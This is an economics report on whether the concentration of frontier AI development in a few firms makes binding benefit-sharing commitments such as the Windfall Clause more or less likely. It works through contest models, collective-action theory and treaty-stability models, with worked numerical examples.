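# Does Market Concentration Weaken or Strengthen AI Developers' Incentive to Share Their Gains?

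## What is a binding benefit-sharing commitment, and how concentrated is AI development?

A benefit-sharing commitment is an AI company's promise to give people outside the company part of what it gains from the technology. Those gains may be profit, shares in the company or access to its models. A handful of companies lead the development of advanced AI, and some of them have said that the public will share in the resulting wealth. Since at least 2019, researchers have been working on ways to turn such statements into obligations. Does having so few leading companies make each of them more or less willing to accept such an obligation?

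Market concentration could plausibly strengthen or weaken AI developers' incentive to share their gains. Three or four companies can monitor each other and reach an agreement that thirty could not, and a company with very large profits has more to share and more reason to worry about public opinion. But a company that expects to dominate also gives up more by promising a share, and it faces less pressure to share because customers, staff and governments have fewer alternatives. These arguments can both be true, partly because "concentration" can refer to several things that don't always change together.

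Here, a developer is a company that builds models at or near the leading edge of capability, and a signer is a developer that has accepted a benefit-sharing commitment. The pledged share, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is the fraction of its gains that a signer promises to give away. A commitment is binding if the developer cannot undo it alone, or would lose a lot by doing so. A contract that a court will enforce makes a commitment binding, as do shares that already belong to somebody else and a punishment that others would really carry out, but a statement on a company's website does not. Binding matters because a promise can be worth making while the money is hypothetical but no longer worth keeping when it falls due, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

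### Forms of sharing

The form researchers have worked out in most detail is a promise to give away part of future profit. The developer pays nothing until the profit arrives, so the promise is easy to make, but the developer also has many years in which it may come to regret it. If the developer transfers shares now instead, the recipients own part of the company immediately and gain or lose with its value, and no later board can simply take the shares back.

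A cap on investors' returns limits what shareholders can earn and sends the excess elsewhere. OpenAI's for-profit arm once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Free or cheap access gives people the product instead of money. The developer gives up computing capacity and sales to provide it, and can end it by changing its prices unless a contract prevents that. Payments to other countries can take any of these forms. They deserve separate mention because taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, while a developer's customers and the workers its models displace may live anywhere.

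Developers could also share with each other. Two rivals might agree that whichever first builds a dominant system will pay the other part of the profits. Such a pact could make the race less intense, because the loser would still get something, but the public might receive nothing. This report counts a pact as benefit sharing only if it gives money, shares or access to someone other than the developers.

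### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *The Windfall Clause* appeared first as a short conference paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and then as a full report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). Under the proposal, a firm would agree by contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. It would sign early, before any firm had a serious prospect of earning such sums. The contract would be with a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the public good.

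O'Keefe and colleagues use an indicative threshold for a windfall of pre-tax profit equal to 1 percent of gross world product, the total output of all the world's economies, in a single year. A fixed dollar threshold would become outdated, because a profit that looks enormous now might look ordinary in a much bigger economy. With world output above $100 trillion a year, the threshold is currently above $1 trillion of annual profit for one firm.

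The sample schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each additional slice of profit. The example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD projects gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | The firm's profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
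| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The firm owes $488.12 billion, or about 9.8 percent of its profit. This average rate is the share of profit that signing costs the firm in such a year. But τ also has a marginal rate under this schedule, 20 percent on the next dollar, which affects how hard the firm will still try to earn more. A firm owes almost nothing on profit below the windfall threshold. If its profit were exactly 1 percent of gross world product, it would owe less than 1 percent of that profit.

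O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent bracket. On 2018 figures, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and Apple, at about 0.06 percent of gross world product, would have owed nothing. The specialist AI developers would still owe nothing either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion in August 2026. Even if $65 billion had all been profit, it would have fallen in the zero bracket. Google is different because the schedule counts consolidated profit, including what a parent company earns from advertising and other businesses.

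That remoteness is deliberate, since a promise about an unlikely event has a low expected cost. In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion outcome by 2060 and owing the same sum every year from then on. Discounting at about 10 percent a year, they estimate an expected cost today of roughly $650 million. (At exactly 10 percent the sum comes to about $1 billion, so they seem to have used a slightly higher rate.) Either figure is within reach of what large companies already give to charity. But a developer that puts its chances at 20 percent faces a cost twenty times as high for the same commitment, which is one reason a company's lead over its rivals affects its incentive to share. The 2020 report suggests that a firm with better odds of a windfall might reasonably pledge a smaller share. It also suggests tying the obligation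 to stock market value, or issuing new shares to a nonprofit once profits pass a set level, as possible alternatives.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause because they thought AI might have the features of a "natural global oligopoly", a world market that tends towards one or a few sellers, and they wanted some of the proceeds to reach everyone else. They also argued that firms would have their own reasons to sign, including goodwill, recruitment and lower political risk. They did not work out whether those reasons get stronger or weaker as the number of firms falls.

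### Four parts of concentration

Market concentration in AI has four parts. The simplest is the number of firms able to build leading models. The others are the capability gap between the leader and the second-ranked developer, the size of the profits that developers earn or can expect, and the ease of entry, meaning how quickly and cheaply a newcomer can get close enough to compete.

An industry can score high on some of these measures and low on others. An industry with two equally matched firms has few competitors and no gap between them, but both firms would earn very little if any outsider could copy their product within weeks. A single leader with twenty imitators may still collect nearly all the profit, even though the industry has many firms.

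Economists and competition authorities often compress market shares into one figure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The method is to square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index leaves out much of what matters for benefit sharing. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000, while a market with one firm at 70 percent and ten at 3 percent each scores 4,990. The index therefore barely distinguishes two equal rivals from one dominant firm, and it doesn't measure profit or entry.

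### The position in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three companies. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were behind it in mid-November, with 62 and 60 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

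The gap at the top is therefore narrow, and it changes quickly. Only three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model scored 50. The order also depends on who does the testing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in October on the index of the research group Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on a November test of work where advanced models are worth most, such as chip design and finance. These rankings cover only released models, so a developer could have a larger lead with models it has not released.

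Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what a leading developer can charge for anything short of its newest models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Flagship open releases since 2024 have mostly trailed by two to six months on the day they came out.

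Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one in cybersecurity. The shorter estimates may understate the gap. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to rely mostly on private tests or withheld answers, the gap between the best closed and best open models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, on purpose or by accident, more easily than to questions they have never seen.

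Capital is also in few hands, though not quite the same ones. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that the large technology companies would add $745 billion in 2026 alone. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, counted nearly $2 trillion in such commitments by August, of which Google accounted for $811 billion, or about two-fifths, and Apple for $57 billion. The seven models with the highest estimated training computation also come from just four companies (OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google), according to Our World in Data. However, about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so Anthropic's absence from that group may mean very little.

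Anyone hoping to join the leaders has to match this spending while it grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows 5-fold a year, that the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold, and that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. If those rates hold, a newcomer who started building one today would face a leading training run that cost about twelve times as much by the time it opened. Anthropic, an established developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

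However, the price of any given level of AI performance is falling fast, which makes it easier to catch up with earlier models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, but less than eighteen months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

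The value of a lead depends more on when prices fall than on their average rate of decline. The price drops fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because the first company to reach that level can charge a premium briefly, until competition and better technology remove it. At the initial rate, the market price of a developer's best work would fall by two-thirds in three months if the developer stood still, around the time the first open-weight equivalent appeared. These figures measure prices, not profits. Nils Lehr, a commenter on the post, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidy may account for part of the fall.

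No single model keeps its advantage for long, but the group of companies able to produce the next one changes slowly. In August, Cloutier and colleagues described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and, in the same article, a fear that cheap open models would destroy the leading developers' margins. Both descriptions seem fair. There are few leading firms, their models differ only slightly in capability, and it is hard for new firms to join them. It is unknown whether any of this will ever produce profits on the scale the Windfall Clause covers.

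### Equilibrium, free riding and participation

Predicting what a few developers will do takes some basic game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of players' choices in which no player would do better by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

Suppose that two developers can each make a pledge that costs the developer making it 3. Each pledge also improves the whole industry's public standing, and that improvement is worth 2 to each developer. If both pledge, each gains 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. But if only one pledges, it loses 1 while the other gains 2. Each developer therefore does better by not pledging, whether or not its rival pledges, so the only Nash equilibrium is that neither pledges and both gain nothing.

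A developer free rides if it makes no pledge but benefits from a rival's. One remedy is an assurance contract, a commitment that takes effect only if a stated number of others sign too. If the two developers use such a contract, neither risks being the only one to pay.

The participation condition is the requirement that a developer expects to do at least as well by signing as by not signing. Let S be what it expects to gain from AI if it signs, before handing over the pledged share, and let N be what it expects to gain if it does not. It will sign willingly only if

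(1 − τ) × S ≥ N, or equivalently τ ≤ 1 − N/S.

If signing would raise a developer's expected gains from 100 (N) to 105 (S), for example through easier hiring or gentler regulation, the developer can afford to pledge just under 5 percent. If signing would not raise its expected gains, it can't afford to pledge anything. The parts of concentration affect S and N separately. A wide capability gap can raise N, because a company with a large lead expects to do well even without goodwill. Large, conspicuous profits can lower N if they make a government more likely to intervene when the company refuses to sign.

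## What would a developer gain or lose by signing alone?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company could sensibly sign without waiting for its rivals, mainly because the promise costs so little at the start. In the 2019 paper, they compare their estimate of the cost, roughly $650 million, with the $446.7 million given by the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015. After adjusting for inflation, signing costs about 60 percent more than Gilead gave. But Gilead's total was for a single year, while the $650 million covers the whole commitment, so the comparison makes signing look more expensive than it is.

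The signer gets goodwill in return. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which companies that spend more on social causes also do better financially. (Profitable companies have more to give away, so it's hard to know how much of that success the giving caused.) They also expect a signer to hire more easily, since many leading AI researchers seem to prefer responsible employers. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one.

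The last benefit is political protection. A government may hesitate to tax a signer heavily or seize its assets if voters expect a payment from it. A promise to pay people worldwide could also help abroad, because seizing the company would anger every other country that stood to gain. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that without the promise, mass unemployment and extreme wealth in a few hands would create huge pressure to tax or expropriate a company with windfall profits, which could cost it more than the clause. The goodwill also starts on the day of signing, decades before any payment.

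This argument depends more on the size of profits than on the other three parts of concentration. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that earned so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. So a single company with conspicuous profits did offer to share them, but as one payment after the fact rather than through a binding promise.

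The capability gap discourages likely winners from signing, because the clause would cost them more. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and suggest that signing is mild evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. The companies most willing to sign alone may therefore be the least likely to owe anything.

Company law probably adds to this. O'Keefe and colleagues think directors of a Delaware corporation could lawfully sign, because a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day they made it. Delaware courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and use the tax-deduction limit of 10 percent of taxable income as a guide. A company with a small chance of a windfall passes that test easily, but a clear leader's promise would have a higher expected cost and be harder to justify.

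### Investors, dilution and avoidance

A developer that signs alone may find it harder to raise money. Suppose an investor wants a return of at least 10 percent a year and the developer's project would earn 12 percent. If the developer gives away a fifth of its profit, the investor gets 9.6 percent and may prefer a rival that has promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid this problem.

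Their tentative answer is to pay the distributor in shares instead of cash, and to let the company sell new preferred shares with a more senior claim on windfall profits. Critics of the clause objected that investors lose about the same either way, because a company can easily sell shares to raise the cash it owes or use cash to buy back shares. A senior claim also doesn't help much, because seniority matters when a company goes bankrupt, and a company that owes a windfall payment is doing very well.

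Exempting new shares from the pledge would protect new investors, but it would also give the founders an easy way to escape their commitment. Suppose a startup with 100 shares pledges 20 percent of the profit on them, then issues 300 exempt shares to investors and staff. The pledge now applies to only a quarter of the shares, so it amounts to 5 percent of the company's profit, and a few more funding rounds would shrink it to almost nothing. A better arrangement is to put shares in a trust on the day of signing, while they are cheap. New shares would then dilute the trust's stake only on the same terms as the founders' own. But the developer would be giving something away immediately, which removes part of the appeal of promising to share profit far in the future.

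O'Keefe and colleagues also consider several ways of dodging payment:

- A signer might book its profits in a subsidiary or parent company. The clause can cover the whole corporate group.
- It might pay the profits out as dividends first. A company can lawfully pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities, and a binding clause is a liability.
- It might sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. The sale price counts as profit, so selling for less than the full value leaves shareholders worse off.

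They expect other loopholes to remain. A clause with loopholes costs a company less to sign, but it should also earn less goodwill, which depends on people believing that the company will pay.

### A contest for one prize

These arguments mostly concern one company by itself. To model how its rivals respond, economists use a Tullock contest, in which several players spend money to win one prize and none of them, including the winner, gets that money back. Each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a firm that spends 30 when its rivals spend a total of 70 has a 30 percent chance.

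A pledge makes the prize worth less to the signer than to its rivals, so the model has to allow for unequal prizes. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, found the equilibrium for that case, and Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, give a convenient formula. If v is what the prize is worth to a firm and n firms are competing, then:

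total spending = (n − 1) ÷ (the sum of 1/v over all the firms)

a firm's chance of winning = 1 − total spending/v

a firm's expected payoff = v × (its chance of winning)²

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and a firm that signs pledges 20 percent of the prize and places no value on what it gives away. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any AI company. If neither firm signs, each spends 25, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 25. If only one signs, the prize is worth 80 to it and 100 to its rival. Total spending is then 1 ÷ (1/80 + 1/100), or about 44.4, and the signer's chance of winning drops to 1 − 44.4/80, or about 44.4 percent. The signer's expected payoff falls from 25 to 80 × 0.444², or about 15.8, while the rival's rises from 25 to about 30.9.

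| Number of firms | Each firm's payoff if none signs | Lone signer's payoff | Each firm's payoff if all sign | Lone signer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15.8 | 20 | 9.2 (37%) |
| 3 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 (62%) |
| 5 | 4 | 0.18 | 3.2 | 3.8 (95%) |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.8 (100%) |

A firm that signs a 20 percent pledge alone can lose 95 percent of its expected payoff, because firms already spend most of the prize's value competing for it. With five firms and no signers, each firm spends 16 for a one-in-five chance at 100, which leaves an expected gain of only 4.

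With six firms, the lone signer gives up. Suppose it stays out and the other n − 1 firms compete for a prize of V. They spend V × (n − 2)/(n − 1) in total. The signer's first dollar would buy it a chance of winning of about one divided by that total, and the prize is worth (1 − τ) × V to it, so the dollar pays for itself only if:

(1 − τ) × V > V × (n − 2)/(n − 1)

This simplifies to n < 1 + 1/τ. Once the number of firms reaches 1 + 1/τ, a lone signer does best to spend nothing. That happens at eleven firms for a 10 percent pledge, six for a 20 percent pledge and three for a 50 percent pledge. With only two firms, the signer still does best to spend something unless it pledges the whole prize.

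With three firms, as at the top of the AI industry now, a developer that alone pledged 9.8 percent would lose about a third of its expected payoff, a large but not ruinous loss. That rate is the average in the Windfall Clause's worked example.

With fewer firms, a developer that signs alone loses a smaller share of its expected profits but a larger absolute amount. The loss is 9.2 with two firms and 3.8 with five, because each firm expected more profit to begin with. Which measure matters depends on the benefit of signing. If political protection saves a given fraction of a company's profits, the percentage loss is the right measure, and concentration makes signing alone more attractive. If the benefit is a fixed amount of good publicity, the absolute loss matters, and the same publicity might cover it in a crowded industry but fall well short in a duopoly.

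A joint commitment also reduces each firm's payoff by more when there are fewer firms. If every firm signs, each firm's payoff falls by τV/n², which is 5 with two firms and 0.8 with five. This is 20 percent of the payoff the firm would otherwise have expected, however many firms there are.

The capability gap also changes the result in Stein's model, which allows contestants to differ in ability. A leader whose spending is 25 percent more productive than its rivals' could give away 20 percent of the prize and still compete as an equal (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), however many rivals it had. If each dollar a leader spent counted four times as much as its only rival's, signing alone would cut its payoff from 64 to about 46. That 27 percent loss is a smaller share of its payoff than the 37 percent a firm with no lead would lose, but again a larger amount of money.

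The recruitment argument also applies here, because a signer that could do the same work for 20 percent less would win back its even chance. If lower wages were the only saving, and the 38 percent wage difference applied in full, wages would have to make up more than half of the signer's spending. That seems unlikely for companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing, which costs the same whatever their reputation.

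The assumption that the signer places no value on the money it gives away is also doubtful. The pseudonymous writer Larks (2023) argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the executives of a winning company would in practice choose where the donations went, and that very rich people with political interests might value this almost as much as personal wealth. In the contest, an executive who owns a tenth of the company has a personal prize of 10, which a 20 percent pledge reduces to 8. But if the executive directs the 20 that the company gives away, and values each of those dollars at more than ten cents, the pledge makes winning more attractive and the signer would spend more on the contest.

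One commenter replied that the Windfall Clause report sends the money to trusts outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company seemed to have set up such a binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design. The objection is much weaker if the contract names the recipients in advance, one of the fixes Larks suggests. The contest figures above apply to such a pledge.

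### A share of the prize or a share of the profit

So far the signer has given away 20 percent of the prize, regardless of what it spent to win. A pledge on profit after all costs has a very different effect. The signer's expected payoff is then:

(1 − τ) × (chance of winning × V − spending)

A pledge of 20 percent of the whole payoff multiplies that payoff by 0.8 at every level of spending, so the most profitable level stays the same. The signer spends what it would have spent without the pledge, and its rivals have no reason to change their spending either. The signer therefore no longer suffers a competitive penalty and loses only the 20 percent it promised. With one rival, it still wins half the time and keeps 20 instead of 25. With four rivals, it keeps 3.2 instead of 4.

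This works perfectly only if the recipients share the losses. If a firm loses the contest, the formula requires the distributor to refund 20 percent of what the firm spent. No charity is likely to agree to this, and the Windfall Clause doesn't require it. The sample schedule is based on each year's pre-tax profit, so a developer that lost money for ten years and then earned a windfall would get no credit for those losses.

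If the signer can instead deduct its own spending when it wins, but gets nothing back when it loses, the deduction helps it a good deal against one rival and very little against four. In the same illustration, a lone signer with one rival expects about 17.6, roughly midway between the 15.8 it gets when it pledges part of the prize and the 20 it gets when it pledges part of its net profit. With four rivals it expects about 0.29, compared with 0.18 when it pledges part of the prize. It spends about 5 in that contest, so the deduction saves it about 1 when it wins, and it seldom wins. The deduction doesn't change the point at which the signer drops out, because a firm about to spend its first dollar has almost nothing to deduct.

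Outside finance also brings real pledges closer to the harsher case. Company accounts deduct interest on a loan as a cost, but not the return that shareholders expect. A developer that raises money by selling shares therefore pledges part of that return along with the rest of its profit, and its investors can invest elsewhere. Google is less exposed because it can fund AI from its advertising profits without attracting new investors.

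OpenAI's history offers some evidence on this, because its cap on returns applied directly to outside investors. In a May 2025 letter, chief executive Sam Altman announced the end of the cap (OpenAI 2025). He wrote that the structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), but not with many strong companies. He also wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and possibly trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman thought easier access to capital would also help with mergers and acquisitions.

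That is close to the contest model's prediction that a company with more rivals and a greater need for outside money finds it harder to keep a costly promise its rivals haven't made. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving a respectable reason for dropping the cap, and the evidence that investors stayed away is mixed. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the company's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual governance, which includes more than the cap. Bloomberg had earlier reported that investors offered more money in the October round than OpenAI was seeking.

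## Is it easier for a few developers to commit together than for many?

A developer that signs alone gives its rivals an advantage, so the obvious remedy is for all developers to sign together. Whether a small group would find that easier depends on what its members gain in common. Easier hiring, for example, benefits only the developer that signs, and the benefit shrinks if every developer signs, because none of them then stands out. Theories of collective action instead concern gains that a developer receives whether or not it has contributed.

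Public acceptance is probably the clearest example of a benefit that also reaches developers who promise nothing. If promises by two developers make people trust the AI industry more, a third that has promised nothing will also meet less opposition. A government that drops a planned tax on AI profits because of those promises may well drop it for every developer. But if it exempts only those that made promises, or if the public judges each company separately, the others miss out on the benefit and refusing to promise becomes riskier.

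Developers might also make a pledge because they want a slower race. In the two-firm contest described earlier, a 20 percent pledge by both firms cuts each one's spending from 25 to 20, because the prize is worth less to them. Each firm's expected payoff also falls from 25 to 20, so the lower spending doesn't make up for what they give away. For the pledge to be worthwhile, they would have to value something else about a slower race, such as a lower risk of accidents.

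### Small groups and large members

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups provide themselves with common goods more readily than large ones. Each member of a small group receives a bigger fraction of the total gain, and sometimes one member's share covers the whole cost. That member will then provide the good even if nobody else contributes.

Whether any developer will pledge alone can depend more on the largest firm's share of sales than on the number of firms. Suppose one developer's pledge costs it 3.5 and brings the industry milder regulation worth 10, from which each firm benefits in proportion to its sales. A developer with 40 percent of sales would get 4, so it would pledge alone. Ten equal firms would get only 1 each, and four equal firms only 2.5 each, so in neither case would any firm pledge alone.

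The leader will still promise less than would be best for the industry. It receives 40 cents of each dollar of common gain, so it stops raising its pledge once another dollar of cost brings the industry less than $2.50. One of ten equal firms would stop once it brought less than $10. The smaller firms then get the milder regulation for free and have little reason to make pledges of their own. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The leader could threaten to cut its pledge unless they contribute, but doing so would hurt the leader more than them, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

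The example assumes that signing costs every firm the same, but a pledge of future profit costs more for a developer that expects more profit. If governments respond to the amount of money pledged, the leader still has the strongest reason to sign, because its pledge achieves the most. If they mainly count signatures, the leader's larger benefit is matched by a proportionally larger cost, so it has no more reason to sign than the other firms.

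Olson thought a group might or might not act together when no member would pay for everything but everyone would notice if one stopped paying. The leading AI developers are probably such a group. There are only about three, and their ranking changes within weeks, so none can be sure of receiving the largest share of a gain that arrives years later.

### Agreements that nobody can impose

Environmental economists have worked on a similar problem, because no authority can force a country to sign a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties that last without such an authority achieve little when many countries share a resource. Unlike countries, developers that sign a contract can be made to pay by a court, but a court can't enforce the contract against a company that never signed it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons*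 (Barrett, 1999) stressed that getting parties to participate is a separate problem from getting them to comply, and that free riding is the hardest part to fix.

In a self-enforcing agreement, no signer would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) says that economists first used these conditions to study cartels, and adds that every signer must also do better than it would with no agreement.

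The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of Barrett's approach in which ten identical countries can cut pollution. Without a treaty, each country gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three sign, each signer gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth signer would get 5,600, less than it gets as an outsider, so it stays out. The ten countries' combined benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200, but would reach 200,000 if all ten signed. The stable three-country treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible improvement.

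In that example, three parties sign whenever there are at least three, so every developer in an industry of three would sign. This result depends on the example's cost and benefit curves. With other curves, the number of signers ranges from none to all.

A simpler example makes the effect of numbers easier to see. Let signing cost a firm 1 and bring 0.3 to every firm in the industry, itself included. If k firms sign:

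each signer's payoff = 0.3 × k − 1

each outsider's payoff = 0.3 × k

A lone signer would lose 0.7 and three signers would lose 0.1 each, but four would gain 0.2 each. Suppose that signers abandon the plan if they would lose by carrying it out. Then exactly four firms sign. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then abandon the plan and the firm that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth firm stays out because the four will go ahead without it, which gives it 1.2 instead of the 0.5 it would get by joining.

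Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. An agreement reaches the smallest size that benefits its members, and everyone else free rides. Having no agreement is also an equilibrium, since no firm gains by being the only one willing to join. David Hume made a similar point about two neighbors who agree to drain a meadow. Each knows that the whole project ends if he fails to do his part, which he would not think if he were one of a thousand neighbors.

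With four firms, then, all of them sign. With ten, four sign and the other six free ride. With three, none sign, because they wouldn't recover their costs even if all three did.

The result changes if each signature produces a fixed total gain of 1.2, which the firms split equally. With four firms, each still gets 0.3 per signature, so all four sign. With three firms, each gets 0.4 per signature, and all three sign. With ten firms, each gets 0.12 per signature, so eight signers would each get 0.96 and lose money, while nine would each get 1.08 and come out slightly ahead.

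| Firms in the industry | Each signature gives every firm 0.3 | Each signature gives the industry 1.2 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No agreement | 3 sign |
| 4 | 4 sign | 4 sign |
| 10 | 4 sign, 6 free ride | 9 sign, 1 free rides |

Which column fits AI depends on the gain. If developers' pledges lead a government not to introduce a licensing system that would cost every company the same amount, adding another company doesn't reduce what the others save, and the first column applies. If the pledges prevent a levy that would raise a fixed sum from the whole industry, the companies split a fixed saving, and the second column applies. For an industry with three leading firms, the two columns give opposite answers.

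The ten-firm cases also don't show which firms would sign. In the first, every firm would rather be one of the six that stay out than one of the four that sign. Carraro and Siniscalco compare this to a game of chicken, in which each player hopes the others will give way. The FAO example has the same problem, though it is easier to tell who would join if some parties gain more than others.

### Conditional signatures

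In the treaty model, the only penalty for leaving is that the remaining signers do less. A developer that has already put its shares in an irrevocable trust can't do less, so its rivals benefit whether or not they sign. A binding, unconditional promise can therefore weaken other developers' reasons to sign.

An assurance contract avoids this by binding no one until enough firms have signed. If the contract requires all ten firms to sign, and each signature brings 0.3 to every firm, then each firm chooses between a net gain of 2 if everyone signs and nothing if it refuses. OpenAI's proposal that all the leading firms give equal stakes would spare each of them the disadvantage of signing alone.

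Almost all international environmental agreements include a weaker version, called a minimum-participation rule, with a threshold based on either the number of members or their contributions, according to *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (2009). If the rule in the ten-firm example required seven signers, each would get 1.1, and the three outsiders would each get 2.1. Outsiders get only 1.2 when four firms sign, so even a firm that plans to stay out has a reason to support the rule. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) set out to explain why countries that don't intend to sign often accept such rules, and found that a partial agreement sustained by a minimum-participation rule can be an equilibrium.

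For AI developers, a threshold based on revenue or computing power might work better than one based on the number of firms. If only the number counted, several companies unlikely to earn a windfall could bring the contract into force without the company most likely to earn one.

Requiring everyone to sign creates a different problem, because any one firm can block the agreement. When nine of the ten have signed, they stand to gain 18 between them, and the tenth can demand most of that in exchange for signing. Any of the ten could try this. Some firms might also refuse on principle or misjudge their own interests. If each firm independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, three firms all agree 73 percent of the time and ten firms only 35 percent. Similarly, *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) found that groups of twelve formed agreements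 about a quarter as often as groups of four in laboratory experiments.

The firms also have to believe that the condition will be enforced. If nine of the ten have signed, they would each gain 1.7 by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may reasonably expect them to waive the condition. The condition is more believable with three firms that split a gain of 1.2. If one refuses, the other two would lose 0.2 each by continuing, so the one that refused can see that they will stop. This seems to be one of the better reasons to expect that a few developers could commit together where many could not, provided competition law lets them negotiate.

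Signers can also encourage others to join by offering benefits that outsiders don't get. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking an environmental treaty to cooperation on technology, where members can keep most of the benefits to themselves. AI developers might reserve joint security research for signers. Paying reluctant parties to join can also help, but their earlier paper *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) found that enlarging an agreement this way requires some commitment from its members beyond self-interest.

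### Repeated dealings

Developers compete with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a rival later for what it does now. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), sets out the standard model of this. The model comes from research on price-fixing, but the same reasoning applies to other agreements.

Suppose that n firms sell identical products and keep their price high, earning a total profit of π in each period, or π/n each. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Keeping to the agreement pays if:

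π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + ...) ≥ π

The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The minimum δ is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. With more firms, each has less to lose if the agreement collapses and more customers to gain by breaking it, so the firms must be more patient for it to hold.

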